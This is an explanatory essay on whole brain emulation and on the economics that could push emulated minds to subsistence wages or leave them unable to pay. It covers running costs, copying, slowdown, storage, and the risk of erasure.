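# Poverty among emulated minds, existential risk and astronomical waste

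## What is an emulated mind, and what does it need to keep existing?

An emulated mind is a particular human brain copied in working detail and run as software. Nobody has made one yet, but philosophers and economists have written about the idea for decades, and some of their questions concern money. An emulated contract lawyer, for example, might remember her childhood, live in a virtual apartment, and draft agreements for clients, while paying monthly rent on the hardware that runs her. Unlike a human tenant, who could miss the rent and stay with a friend, she needs that hardware to think at all, so she will stop running if neither she nor anyone else pays for it.

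### How a brain would become software

The technique that would create an emulated mind is called whole brain emulation. The standard account is the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It divides the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and simulating the model on a computer.

Researchers now scan small brains and pieces of larger ones by methods that destroy the tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometers thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. The images need very high resolution because the thinnest nerve fibers can be 50 nanometers wide or less. Software then traces every cell from one image to the next, finds the synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another), estimates the strength of each one, and records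 this in a database.

To simulate the brain from the database, modelers need a rule for each kind of part that determines what it does next, given its present state and incoming signals. The computer applies these rules to every part repeatedly, typically once for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time. If the parts list is complete enough and the rules are good enough, the simulation should behave like the original brain.

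An emulated mind also needs surroundings. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected an "upload," his word for an emulated mind, to go mad or attempt suicide if it had no connection to a world. He thought crude eyes and fingers might be enough for a novelist or a mathematician, but most other trades would need a good robot body or virtual reality. How closely a new body must match the old one is an open question. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that hormones and the mechanics of particular limbs seem to shape temperament and skill, but that people who lose limbs, organs and even retinas remain recognizably themselves.

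This procedure doesn't require anyone to understand how thinking works. Hanson compared it to porting software, which a programmer can move to a new machine without knowing why it works, so long as she knows the language it was written in. Designing an intelligent program from scratch is a different task, and the resulting program would not have any person's memories. A program that only imitates a person is not an emulation either. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

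### Would it work, and would it feel anything?

Writing about the lives of emulated minds assumes that a copied brain could work as the original did and that the copy would have experiences that matter.

A working copy is possible only if some level of detail coarser than the atom is enough to reproduce a brain, which nobody has established. Computers have such a level, since an engineer can reproduce everything a chip calculates by tracking ones and zeros, without modelling the current in each transistor. Turbulent fluids lack one, because a model that omits the small swirls soon gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that if brains are like turbulence in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most participants at the workshop behind their roadmap guessed that the level needed lies somewhere between the firing of individual nerve cells and the chemistry inside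 them.

The available evidence comes mostly from small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no team had recorded, cell by cell, more than 90 percent of any animal's brain at once. In humans, the largest volume mapped down to the synapse was about one cubic millimeter of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells. Work on flies is much further along. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and others. It was the largest brain map so far, and hobbyists soon connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and that nobody had uploaded a fly. Minnick,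 Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) came closer a month later in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They connected 172,433 model neurons according to the map of a female fly and put them, untrained, in a simulated body. The simulated fly walked around obstacles to 95 percent of the odor sources, compared with 18 percent when the team shuffled the connections. This suggests that the wiring accounts for a good deal of behavior, but not all of it. In separate tests, the fly's escape signal reached the muscle's motor neuron only after the team added by hand an electrical connection that the map doesn't record. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, according to State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which expects emulations of animals with under a million neurons to be possible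 within the decade. For humans, Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the likely wait at a few decades.

Progress with flies does little to settle the separate dispute over whether a copy would feel anything. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is among those who doubt it would. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum 2022) argues that a belief seems to be whatever is caused by perception, combines with desires to produce action, and serves as a premise in reasoning. Any system with a state that plays this role has the belief, even if the system is made of silicon. Seeing green is harder to define this way, because there seems to be more to it than its causes and effects. Theories of consciousness also disagree about whether a state is conscious because of a thought about it, the spread of information across the brain's systems, or something in the biology itself. On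 a biological theory, a perfect copy of the wiring might have no experiences.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. For conscious experience, that inference seems premature, because a faithful copy of a person's brain would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Hanson made the more modest prediction that many people would believe such a copy has feelings, since it must act as if it does.

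An economy of emulated minds requires only copies that can do jobs. Whether poverty is bad for them depends on whether they have experiences. If they have none, an emulation that runs out of money is an idle machine and no one suffers. Whether the copy is the same person as the original is a further puzzle. It matters a lot to someone deciding whether to be scanned, but less to an emulated lawyer who owes rent, because the lawyer exists whatever the answer is.

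### What running one costs

Her rent has to cover several things:

- hardware: processors, memory, and the links that carry signals between chips;
- electricity;
- cooling, since all that electricity ends up as heat;
- space, meaning a building and the land under it;
- communication lines, without which she could not reach clients or friends.

Somebody also pays for her virtual apartment, or for a robot body if she uses one, and for repairs as the machines wear out.

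Nobody knows how much computing an emulated mind would need. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. At the low end, Hanson imagined a body seven millimeters tall, with a brain running about 260 times faster than a human's, on roughly 16 watts, but he assumed molecular-scale mechanical computers that no one has built. On existing hardware, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It used 14,012 graphics processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that rate, one day of experience would take the whole cluster two to four months, and the network was built to test scale, not to reproduce any particular person's wiring.

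The price of running an emulated mind should fall a long way, though perhaps more slowly than one would expect from headline chip speeds. The main hardware bottlenecks for simulating large brains are now memory and the links between chips, which have improved more slowly than processors. Methods that update a cell only when a signal arrives could cut the price by several orders of magnitude. The economic argument about emulated minds requires only that the running cost stay above zero and that somebody have to pay it.

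### Copying, speed and storage

An emulated mind differs from a human worker in three ways that matter for what it earns and what it owes.

An emulated mind can be copied with its skills intact. A machine reads the state of an emulated lawyer's brain model and writes it into a second set of hardware while she carries on working. The two minds are identical for an instant, and then their experiences diverge. The copy can draft a contract in her first minute, whereas a human lawyer needs more than twenty years of upbringing and school. In Hanson's example of a contract lawyer, the original keeps her painting, her spouse and her job. The copy starts without them, perhaps with a loan to buy her hardware, and has her own running cost from the first second. The supply of lawyers can then grow about as fast as factories can make the machines and someone will pay for them, which is why copying could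 push wages down toward the running cost. Copying also makes theft frightening, because a pirate who gets hold of one copy could make millions more and force them to work.

Emulated minds can also run at different speeds, so subjective time, which is time as the mind experiences it, needn't match the calendar. At 260 times human speed, the month between one rent day and the next would last the lawyer more than twenty-one years. At a thousandth of human speed, it would last about three quarters of an hour. The monthly cost of running a mind depends on its speed, because each subjective hour takes roughly the same amount of computing however quickly it passes. Running 260 times faster costs something like 260 times as much per month.

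The third difference is that an emulated mind can stop without being lost, because a computer can save its state as data. The 2008 roadmap's lowest estimate for a human brain is about 600 terabytes. While stored, a mind doesn't think, feel or experience time passing. It needs only a storage medium and someone to look after it, which should cost far less than running it. Hanson saw this as near-immortality for those who could afford it, since a backup could replace a mind destroyed in an accident. A starving person can't pause until food arrives, but the lawyer could in principle stop in March and resume in June, or a century later, provided that the data survive and somebody decides to pay.

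### Subsistence, welfare and a life worth living

For a biological human, subsistence means enough food, warmth and shelter to stay alive. For an emulated mind, it means enough to cover its running cost, and a subsistence wage covers that cost with nothing left over. This threshold is in one respect sharper than the human one, because the hardware bill for a given speed is either paid or not, whereas hunger weakens a body gradually. But the threshold also depends on the speed, so a wage that is too low at human speed might be ample at a tenth of it.

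Subsistence describes a mind's budget, not its welfare, which is how well or badly its life goes for it. If virtual surroundings are cheap, the lawyer might earn a subsistence wage and still have a beautiful apartment, good friends and work she enjoys. A mind with plenty of money could also be miserable, for example if someone tortured it, which Hanson pointed out they could do without leaving a physical trace.

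A life worth living is one with welfare above zero, so that it is good for the one who lives it. Hanson described it as "better to have existed than not." In his example, a lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy would see its life that way, and if its wages plus interest on any starting wealth would meet some minimum standard of living. She has to guess the copy's opinion because it doesn't exist yet, but it will start with her tastes and memories, so her guess should be better than most parents' guesses about a child. Her minimum may also be well above the bare running cost, because she might refuse on the copy's behalf a life of work with no leisure. The wage that just keeps an emulated mind running need not be the wage at which its life becomes worth living.

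An emulated mind is destitute when it has too little income and wealth to pay its running cost. An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out early or permanently lose most of what it could have become. Astronomical waste is Bostrom's term for the good lost while the resources of the cosmos go unused.

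## Why might emulated minds become too poor to keep running?

In 1994 Hanson argued that copying would push the wages of emulated minds down toward their running cost, because a high wage for any kind of work gives people a reason to make more minds who can do it. In his basic story, everyone involved agrees to each copy without being cheated or coerced, and the copy herself may be glad to exist.

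### From one lawyer to millions

In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If she has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around, and lawyers earn well above the minimum she would accept, the copy needs no starting money. It can repay a loan for its hardware out of its fees and still prefer existing to not existing.

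Second and third copies are then worth making for the same reason. Each copy lowers the wage slightly by adding to the supply of lawyers, and the copying continues until expected income falls to the lawyer's minimum. The profession's wage is then close to the lowest that any capable lawyer willing to be copied will accept. More lawyers are working than ever before, and a large share of them are copies of one woman, but lawyers who hold out for higher pay have lost their jobs.

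This can also happen in a trade that no emulated mind has learned yet. If the wage is high enough to cover the cost of training, lenders can finance a copy to learn the trade and then finance copies of the graduate. Hanson compared the result to software, which costs a lot to write once and little to duplicate.

He saw two points at which wages could stop falling. They reach a limit of values when almost no capable mind thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage, even though a copy could still earn enough to cover its costs. They reach a limit of subsistence when minds can't live on less, because any further cut in their standard of living would reduce their productivity so much that they couldn't afford even the lower standard. Subsistence can therefore include more than the cost of hardware. If an hour of rest adds more to the value of a lawyer's drafting than the hour costs to compute,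 a lawyer who skips it earns less overall, so competition won't eliminate that rest, though it will eliminate leisure that doesn't pay for itself.

Hanson granted that few people today who would make productive workers would accept subsistence wages. If values stayed as they are, wages might stop falling while they were still comfortable. But he expected values to change, because only minds willing to copy themselves at a given wage would leave copies at that wage, and a copy inherits her original's outlook far more exactly than a child inherits a parent's. After enough rounds of copying, most of the population would descend from the few people who were most willing to work for little and who "value life even when life is hard." Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people, since they are the most likely to repay.

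Hanson measured wages per unit of work, so selection can favor a lawyer who wants twice a rival's pay but drafts three times as many contracts. He also didn't expect minds to become as poor as possible, because the minds that do best in the long run spend little on themselves and invest well. A lineage that copied itself wildly because it enjoyed having copies would grow fast at first, but it would eventually fall behind in both numbers and wealth to lineages that made copies only when they were profitable.

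### A model of the fall in wages

A standard equation gives a sense of how much copying it would take. Let *Y* be total output, *N* the number of workers, *K* the capital they work with (offices, factories, land) and *A* the level of technology:

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>½</sup> × *N*<sup>½</sup>

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Under this equation, that wage is half of average output per worker, and the other half goes to the owners of capital. If *A* and *K* stay fixed, four times as many workers produce twice as much, so each earns half as much.

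Suppose wages start at 100 times running cost. For wages to fall to running cost, the population must grow by a factor of 100 squared, or 10,000, which takes about 13 doublings. The table counts the starting population as one and measures money in units of one mind's running cost.

| Population | Wage per worker | Total output | Income of capital owners | Left to all workers after running costs |
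|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

By the last row, total output is 100 times higher than at the start and output per worker is 100 times lower. The owners of capital are 100 times richer. Workers as a group also do well for most of the way because there are so many more of them, but the last two doublings eliminate everything they had left after paying for their hardware. Society is much richer even after paying all running costs, which is why Hanson could predict both falling wages and rising total wealth. In this model, all the final surplus belongs to people who own something other than their own labor. For example, a lawyer who bought shares early is rich, but her copies are poor because they own no shares, even though they have the same talents.

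The number of doublings depends on the exponent. Korinek (2021), in slides on technology that replaces workers, puts labor's share of output in modern economies at 60 percent. With an exponent of 0.6 for labor, the population would have to grow 100,000-fold, which takes about 17 doublings. That would take 17 years at one doubling a year, but Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, thought that a population of emulated minds could double in days or less. Hanson described slower growth, since the population can grow only as fast as factories build hardware and employers find places for new workers.

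Widespread refusal to copy wouldn't delay the fall in wages much either. In the original model, with its exponent of one half, suppose 990 of 1,000 emulated lawyers refuse to make copies, while the other ten will make them for any wage above twice running cost. Wages fall to that level when there are 2.5 million lawyers, which takes about 18 doublings if only ten make copies, compared with about 11 if all 1,000 do. Refusal can hold wages up only if it is nearly universal among people who can do the work, or if someone enforces it.

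### Could growth outrun copying?

The weakest assumption in the model is that capital stays fixed. Factories can build more factories, and if *K* grows as fast as *N*, the wage doesn't fall, because doubling both doubles output. Korinek points out more generally that if people can reproduce every input to production, the economy can grow without limit just by accumulating more of them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) therefore treats wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

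So mass poverty requires that workers depend on some input that can't multiply as fast as they can. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organization Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) tried to identify this input. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. AGI would affect the labor market much as emulated minds would, since an employer could run as many instances as the hardware allows. He suggests that the scarce input could be ordinary physical capital in the short term, and land and energy in the long term. Doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project, whereas the world's supply of computing doubles every few years. If production also requires land, which nobody can make more of, doubling both workers and machines less than doubles output, and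 wages fall even if investment keeps pace with copying.

Better technology, by contrast, raises wages. In the worked example, doubling *A* doubles the wage at every population size, so the population must double two more times before wages fall to running cost. Technology has grown faster than population for two centuries, and Barnett thinks this could continue for years after AGI arrives, because machines would do research too. He doubts it can continue forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He presents these estimates as guesses, and they concern biological workers, who need food, rather than emulated ones.

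Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by comparing growth rates. Malthus's prediction that population growth would hold living standards down seems to have failed over the last two hundred years. Bostrom's explanation is that modern people don't want as many children as they could support, and that human reproduction is slow. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Emulated minds could be copied without that delay, and selection for minds that like making copies could remove the reluctance. Their population could then grow exponentially and outgrow its resources. Even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain new territory only at a rate proportional to the square of elapsed time. Between years 1,000 and 10,000 of such an expansion, its volume would grow 1,000-fold, while a population that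 doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>27</sup>.

This is a strong argument that average incomes can't stay high forever if copying is unrestrained, but it gives little indication of when they would fall. Minds could live well for a very long time on the resources of one solar system if their numbers grew slowly. Whether they do depends on what they want and what rules they live under.

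Rapid growth might not help wages even in the short run. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which capital and technology both grow and machine minds can do any job a human can. While these machines are expensive, wages rise with the economy, as they have historically. Once building them is profitable, investors keep adding them until a worker, human or machine, earns just enough to repay the price of the hardware, so wages fall with the price of computers. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, including computer prices that halve every two years, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. After six years of growth at that rate, the economy would be roughly 16 times larger, with wages at an eighth of their former level and more than 100 times as many workers.

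That fall in wages threatens emulated minds less than it threatens humans, because the cheaper computers that lower their wages also lower their running costs. An emulated lawyer who earns an eighth as much can still pay for her hardware if it also costs an eighth as much. A human lawyer in the same market is in much more trouble, since her groceries haven't fallen in price as much as her wages.

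The economist Maxwell Tabarrok is more hopeful about humans. His *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) argues against the fear that machines will leave human work with no value. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that humans will be in trouble if AGI is plentiful and cheaper than keeping a human alive, even if it isn't free. Barnett makes the same point about comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything. The principle guarantees a gain, but the gain could be too small to buy food. Tabarrok's follow-up, *What About The Horses*, acknowledges that some critics accept his literal claim and dispute only whether labor will be worth enough to live on. They seem to be right that this is what matters, since the number of horses collapsed after the engine arrived even though they could still pull carts.

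### How close to the limit?

Competition rarely drives a price all the way down to the cost of production, and the remaining gap matters a great deal for emulated minds. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of such minds, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to lie within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and its utilities once emulations of about 1,000 different people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to make to them. He calls such wages Malthusian and notes that they were normal for most humans before industry and for nearly all animals ever.

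"Within a factor of four" could describe very different standards of living. A reviewer of Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) on the Bayesian Investor blog asks whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent above. The reviewer thinks Hanson hints at 50 percent and worries that short summaries of the book will lose the distinction.

An emulated mind that earns four times its running cost can work for one month and then live for three without working. If it earns 50 percent more than its running cost, it has to work two months to afford one month off. If it earns only 1 percent more, it has to work 100 months, or more than eight years. A small margin also makes ordinary price changes dangerous. Hanson estimates that emulated minds would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, so a 10 percent rise in energy prices would raise running costs by about 5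 percent. A mind with a 50 percent margin could easily absorb the increase, but a mind with a 1 percent margin and no savings couldn't pay its next bill.

Workers' chances of keeping a wider margin depend partly on whether they can act together. Hanson noted in 1994 that his argument needs enough willing minds that they "can't effectively conspire" to keep wages high. He also thought some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to protect their price. In his 2016 book, he treats the copy lineage, which he calls a clan, as the natural unit for bargaining over pay, because its members trust one another more than identical twins do.

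In the worked model, a single lineage that controlled an entire line of work and wanted the largest total surplus for its members would stop copying at the 2,500-fold row of the table, where wages are twice running cost. If two equal lineages each chose their numbers to maximize their own surplus, wages would settle about 33 percent above running cost. With ten lineages the margin would be about 5 percent, and with fifty about 1 percent. The exact figures depend on how sharply the wage falls as workers are added, but in general a lineage gains from restraint when it has few rivals, and one more competent lineage can undo much of that gain. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages in the economy. They could keep comfortable margins if each dominated its own specialty, but if dozens of them could all do contract law, an emulated lawyer would earn barely more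 than her running cost. He also thinks that stopping such competition everywhere would require strong global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to manage.

### Cheaper software

So far the lawyer's competitors have been other emulated minds, who cost about as much to run as she does. Ordinary software might cost far less.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) analyzes an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Wages don't fall to zero in this economy, because computing is never free and a person who does a job saves the computing it would otherwise use. But no worker can earn more than the value of that saved computing, since an employer would then automate the job. Restrepo has biological workers in mind. The limit is harsher for an emulated lawyer, because she is already a program that does a lawyer's work, so replacing her takes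 at most the computing needed to run another copy of her. In the long run, she can therefore earn at most roughly her running cost. If some other program can draft the same contracts with a hundredth of the computing, her wage falls to about a hundredth of her running cost.

No amount of thrift would help her then. Running at half speed wouldn't help either, because it would halve both her running cost and the number of contracts she drafts, so she would still lose money on every hour she works. Slowing down stretches only income that doesn't depend on work, such as interest on savings.

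Hanson's forecast assumes that this wouldn't happen for a long time. The 2016 book supposes that other artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulated minds arrive. That now looks unlikely. A human emulation is probably decades away, while ordinary AI already does a wide range of mental work and is quickly getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a conservative trend in which the cost of a given AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Hanson's choice of a contract lawyer as an example now looks unlucky, though a footnote in the 1994 article suggested that the hardware of the time might already be good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

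Some jobs may take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumption that automating any kind of task takes about the same amount of computing. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, can take far more computing to reproduce than mathematics or logic. If the gap is several orders of magnitude, humans could keep physical jobs for a long time, or forever if computing power stops growing. An emulated plumber with a robot body might be protected too, because her brain already has those skills. But she would have to pay for the body, and her employer could still hire more copies of her, since the difficulty of automating plumbing protects her only from other kinds of software.

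If ordinary AI arrives first, Hanson's population explosion may never start. Lenders finance copies because copies can repay them, and few would finance a copy that costs more to run than it can earn. So there might be far fewer poor emulated minds. But anyone who did become an emulation, perhaps to outlive a failing body, couldn't count on a job to cover her running costs and would need savings, a pension or someone else's generosity.

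### Low wages and high incomes

Barnett stresses that his prediction about wages doesn't imply starvation, because people could live on dividends, government support or charity. The economist Bryan Caplan drew the same distinction between wages and income on the blog Econlib (2011) after a conversation with Hanson. The two agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, but that biological humans would consume much more because they would also own land, capital and robots. Caplan summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots," after the economist Julian Simon, who thought that growing populations make people richer.

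The slogan is too optimistic about humans and possibly about ownership. Many humans own little besides their ability to work, so they would be in much the same position as a new copy, but with a higher cost of living. In Hanson's growth model, the rise in human incomes depends on humans keeping a constant share of all capital, but nothing in the model ensures that they keep that share or that it is spread evenly among them.

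Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less after AGI than before it, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He notes that this reasoning fails if the zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for land or other scarce resources. It also works poorly for copies, because it compares a fixed group of workers before and after a change in technology, and a newly copied lawyer wasn't part of the earlier economy. If she left the market, she would still have her skills and her debts, and she would still need hardware to run on.

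A high wage share of total income would also be poor evidence that emulated workers were doing well. The share of world income paid as wages rises in Hanson's *The Age of Em* but falls to zero in Restrepo's model. Much of this disagreement is about how to classify the income. Hanson counts an emulated mind as a worker, so part of the value it produces is a wage, while Restrepo counts computers that do human work as capital. If a mind spends its whole wage on renting hardware, the hardware's owner receives that money under either classification.

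### From a low wage to an unpaid bill

Some emulated minds could become too poor to keep running because minds differ from one another and their circumstances change over time. If every mind earned exactly its running cost every month, all of them would be poor, but none would have to stop.

The market wage covers the costs of an efficient worker, but a less efficient one may run at a loss. An emulated lawyer who needs 10 percent more computing than her rivals to draft the same contract loses money on each one if they have bid the margin down to 5 percent. This can happen even if she has done nothing wrong. Hanson expects emulated minds to become mentally inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones.

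Debt makes the problem worse, particularly while hardware is getting cheaper. Suppose a new copy earns 150 a month, repays 50 on the loan for her hardware and spends 50 on energy and cooling. If wages halve in two years along with computer prices, as in Hanson's growth model, she will earn 75 a month, but her loan payment, energy and cooling will still cost 100. Newer copies will be able to live on 75 because their machines were cheaper. A careful lender would foresee this and ask for larger payments early on, which would protect the lender's money but leave the copy less to live on in her first years.

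In 1994 Hanson described opportunities in which a copy might make a great deal of money but would most likely fail and lose her hardware. Many people would refuse to create such a copy. Others might regard the loss as little worse than forgetting a party, since the original and her other copies would carry on. If the occasional success pays for all the failures, a lineage that accepts these gambles will grow faster than one that doesn't, and Hanson expected selection to favor it. A lineage could then be wealthy as a whole even though most of its copies ran out of money.

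## What happens to an emulated mind that cannot pay?

An emulated lawyer whose income no longer covers her running cost can work longer hours, run more slowly, or stop and wait in storage. If none of these is possible, whoever controls her hardware may erase her. In 1994 Hanson wrote of copies who run out of money and have to be "evicted" from brain and body. An evicted mind survives only if somebody saves her state before reusing the machine.

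### Working more, and working without sleep

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulated minds to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. An emulated lawyer pays for computing even while she sleeps and relaxes. If 12 hours of work just cover a full day's computing, she must work more than 13 hours after a 10 percent pay cut, and 18 hours after a cut of one third. At some point she becomes so tired that the extra hours earn nothing.

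She could instead cut the hours that already earn nothing. She could pause between clients or, more drastically, use what Hanson calls a spur, a copy who starts rested at the beginning of a workday and ends, or retires to a slow speed, when the day is over. A spur who works 12 hours and stops uses 12 hours of computing, while the lawyer uses 24 to produce the same contracts. Hanson estimates that this reduces computing by a factor of two or three, but whatever the spur could have learned from the task is lost. He expects spurs to do most of the work in the economy, often in tasks that take one subjective hour.

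A wage that covers a spur's costs may therefore cover only half the cost of a continuous life. A lawyer doing routine work who insists on continuing as the same copy the next day could become too expensive to employ.

### Running slower

Slowing down can help a mind who has savings, though not one who lives on her wages, and it helps mostly because of interest.

Let *c* be the yearly cost of running at human speed, *F* the lawyer's savings, and *s* her speed as a fraction of human speed. If cost is proportional to speed, she pays *s* × *c* a year, and her savings last *F*/(*s* × *c*) calendar years. She experiences a fraction *s* of that time, or *F*/*c* subjective years, whatever her speed. If her savings cover one year at human speed, they also cover a thousand years at a thousandth of that speed, and she experiences one year either way.

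If her savings earn a yearly return *r*, she can live on the interest forever at the speed

*s* = *rF*/*c*

An emulated mind who has saved the cost of running for one year at human speed, and earns 5 percent a year on it, can run at one-twentieth of human speed on the returns alone. After a century she has experienced five years and still has all her savings.

Stopping completely for a while works even better. If storage costs almost nothing, a mind with savings equal to one year's running cost at human speed could in principle invest them at 5 percent and stop for about 61 years. The savings would by then have grown to twenty years' cost, and the interest would pay for running at human speed indefinitely.

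These results assume stable prices, so *r* must be the return after adjusting for changes in running cost. If hardware and energy become cheaper, her money lasts longer. If running costs halved every two years, her savings would buy 32 times as much computing after a decade, even without interest. If energy or land becomes scarcer, her savings buy less. The results also assume secure property, so that no thief, tax collector or creditor takes her money, and no failed bank loses it, while she is too slow to notice.

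Saving could be especially rewarding in the economy Hanson imagines, which he expects to double in size every few weeks. His 1994 article suggested that interest rates would rise with the speed of the minds who dominate the economy. If investments doubled every month, one month's running cost at human speed would earn enough to pay for that speed indefinitely. A lawyer who works at a thousand times human speed would spend that much in about 44 minutes of calendar time, so she could retire to human speed after saving one subjective month of her running costs. But a mind who earns barely more than her running cost would need years to save that amount, and one who is still paying off her hardware may never manage it.

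A slow life is also lonelier. At one-twentieth speed, the lawyer experiences an hour's conversation with a friend who runs at human speed as three minutes. Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts and expects the usual view of a virtual space to leave them out unless someone asks to see them.

### The slowest speed worth paying for

A slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one, so its cost can't keep falling in proportion to its speed. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* how this limits the savings from slowing a mind down. While computing makes up most of the cost, halving a mind's speed nearly halves the total. Once memory costs as much as computing, halving the speed saves only a quarter, and further slowing soon saves almost nothing. The slowest worthwhile speed, as a fraction of human speed, is therefore roughly the yearly cost of memory divided by the yearly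 cost of computing at human speed.

Hanson estimated this speed from figures that Grace's research group, AI Impacts, had collected on the brain's memory and computing capacity. His range was 10<sup>-14</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10<sup>-10</sup>. The table shows how much time a mind would experience at various speeds. It includes a two-year period because Hanson thinks the age of emulated minds might last about that long before something stranger replaces it.

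| Speed relative to a human | Experience in 2 calendar years | Experience in 1,000 calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 5 weeks | 50 years |
| 1/1,000 | 18 hours | 1 year |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1 minute | 9 hours |
| 10<sup>-10</sup> | 6 thousandths of a second | 3 seconds |
| 10<sup>-14</sup> | less than a millionth of a second | 0.3 thousandths of a second |

At the middle estimate, a mind that had been running since the universe began would have experienced about a year. Grace writes that "immortality looks a lot like dying." A mind at this speed can't hold a conversation, follow the news or object to a change in her contract. Running this slowly is barely better than being stored, and in both cases her hope lies in running faster later.

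The same estimates imply that storing a mind costs very little compared with running it. If storage costs a ten-billionth as much as running, then at 5 percent interest, the money needed to run a mind for a sixteenth of a second would pay to store it forever. At the expensive end of the range, the money needed to run it for ten and a half minutes would be enough. These figures use 2015 hardware prices and assume that memory and computing get cheaper at similar rates. Memory has lagged behind processors, so the minimum speed is probably higher. But even if storage cost a thousandth as much as running, the money needed to run a mind for about a week would pay to store it indefinitely.

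So the price of memory alone would rarely force anyone to erase a mind. Other expenses could matter more, such as replacing worn-out drives, guarding against thieves who want a free worker, and paying a trustee. A creditor might want to erase a copy who knows a client's secrets. Or the lawyer might have no money left, and nobody might be willing to pay even a small bill for her.

### What a slow or stored mind depends on

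A mind that runs slowly faces more wars, bankruptcies and changes of government for each year she experiences, because more calendar time passes. Hanson therefore expects the instability of the surrounding civilization to limit how long slow retirees live.

If each calendar year brings a chance *q* of a disaster that destroys the lawyer and all her backups, she can expect to last about 1/*q* calendar years. If she lives on interest at speed *rF*/*c*, she can expect about *rF*/(*cq*) subjective years, compared with *F*/*c* if she spends everything quickly in a safe period. Slowing down gives her more subjective time only if the interest rate exceeds the yearly chance of disaster. With savings that cover one subjective year, a 5 percent return and a 1 percent yearly risk, she can expect five subjective years. If the risk is 10 percent, she can expect only six months, and she would do better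 to spend her savings at once.

Storage carries the same risk. At 1 percent a year, the lawyer who is stored for 61 years has a 54 percent chance of still existing afterward. Somebody must also restart her, and she can't remind them. Her trustee may earn a fee for as long as she stays off. Her knowledge of contract law will be six decades out of date, so employers will have little reason to pay for her hardware, and the people who loved her may be dead or stored themselves. Her prospects are much better if she has money in her own name and a court will enforce an instruction to restart her on a set date. A mind stored because she was destitute depends on charity or on someone's curiosity about the past.

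### Slumps and obsolete skills

Copies of one emulated lawyer may have the same skills, small margin and lender, so a change that makes one insolvent can make a million insolvent on the same day. A contraction in a human economy affects people with different skills, savings and landlords, so they are less likely to become insolvent all at once.

In the worked model of the previous section, wages fall with the square root of the population. Suppose wages equal running cost when a slump cuts output by 10 percent at every population size. Wages return to running cost only if the number of workers falls to 81 percent of its former level, so 19 percent of them can no longer pay. None of them has to stop, because the economy would save just as much computing if everyone ran at 81 percent of their former speed. But a worker gains nothing by slowing down alone, so somebody would have to organize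 the slowdown.

If wages fell, hardware owners would do better to accept a low rent than to leave their machines idle. Hardware rent is about half of running costs in Hanson's forecast, so rent cuts could offset a fall in wages of up to half before it made financial sense to turn the machines off. But owners with debts of their own might not cut rents fast enough.

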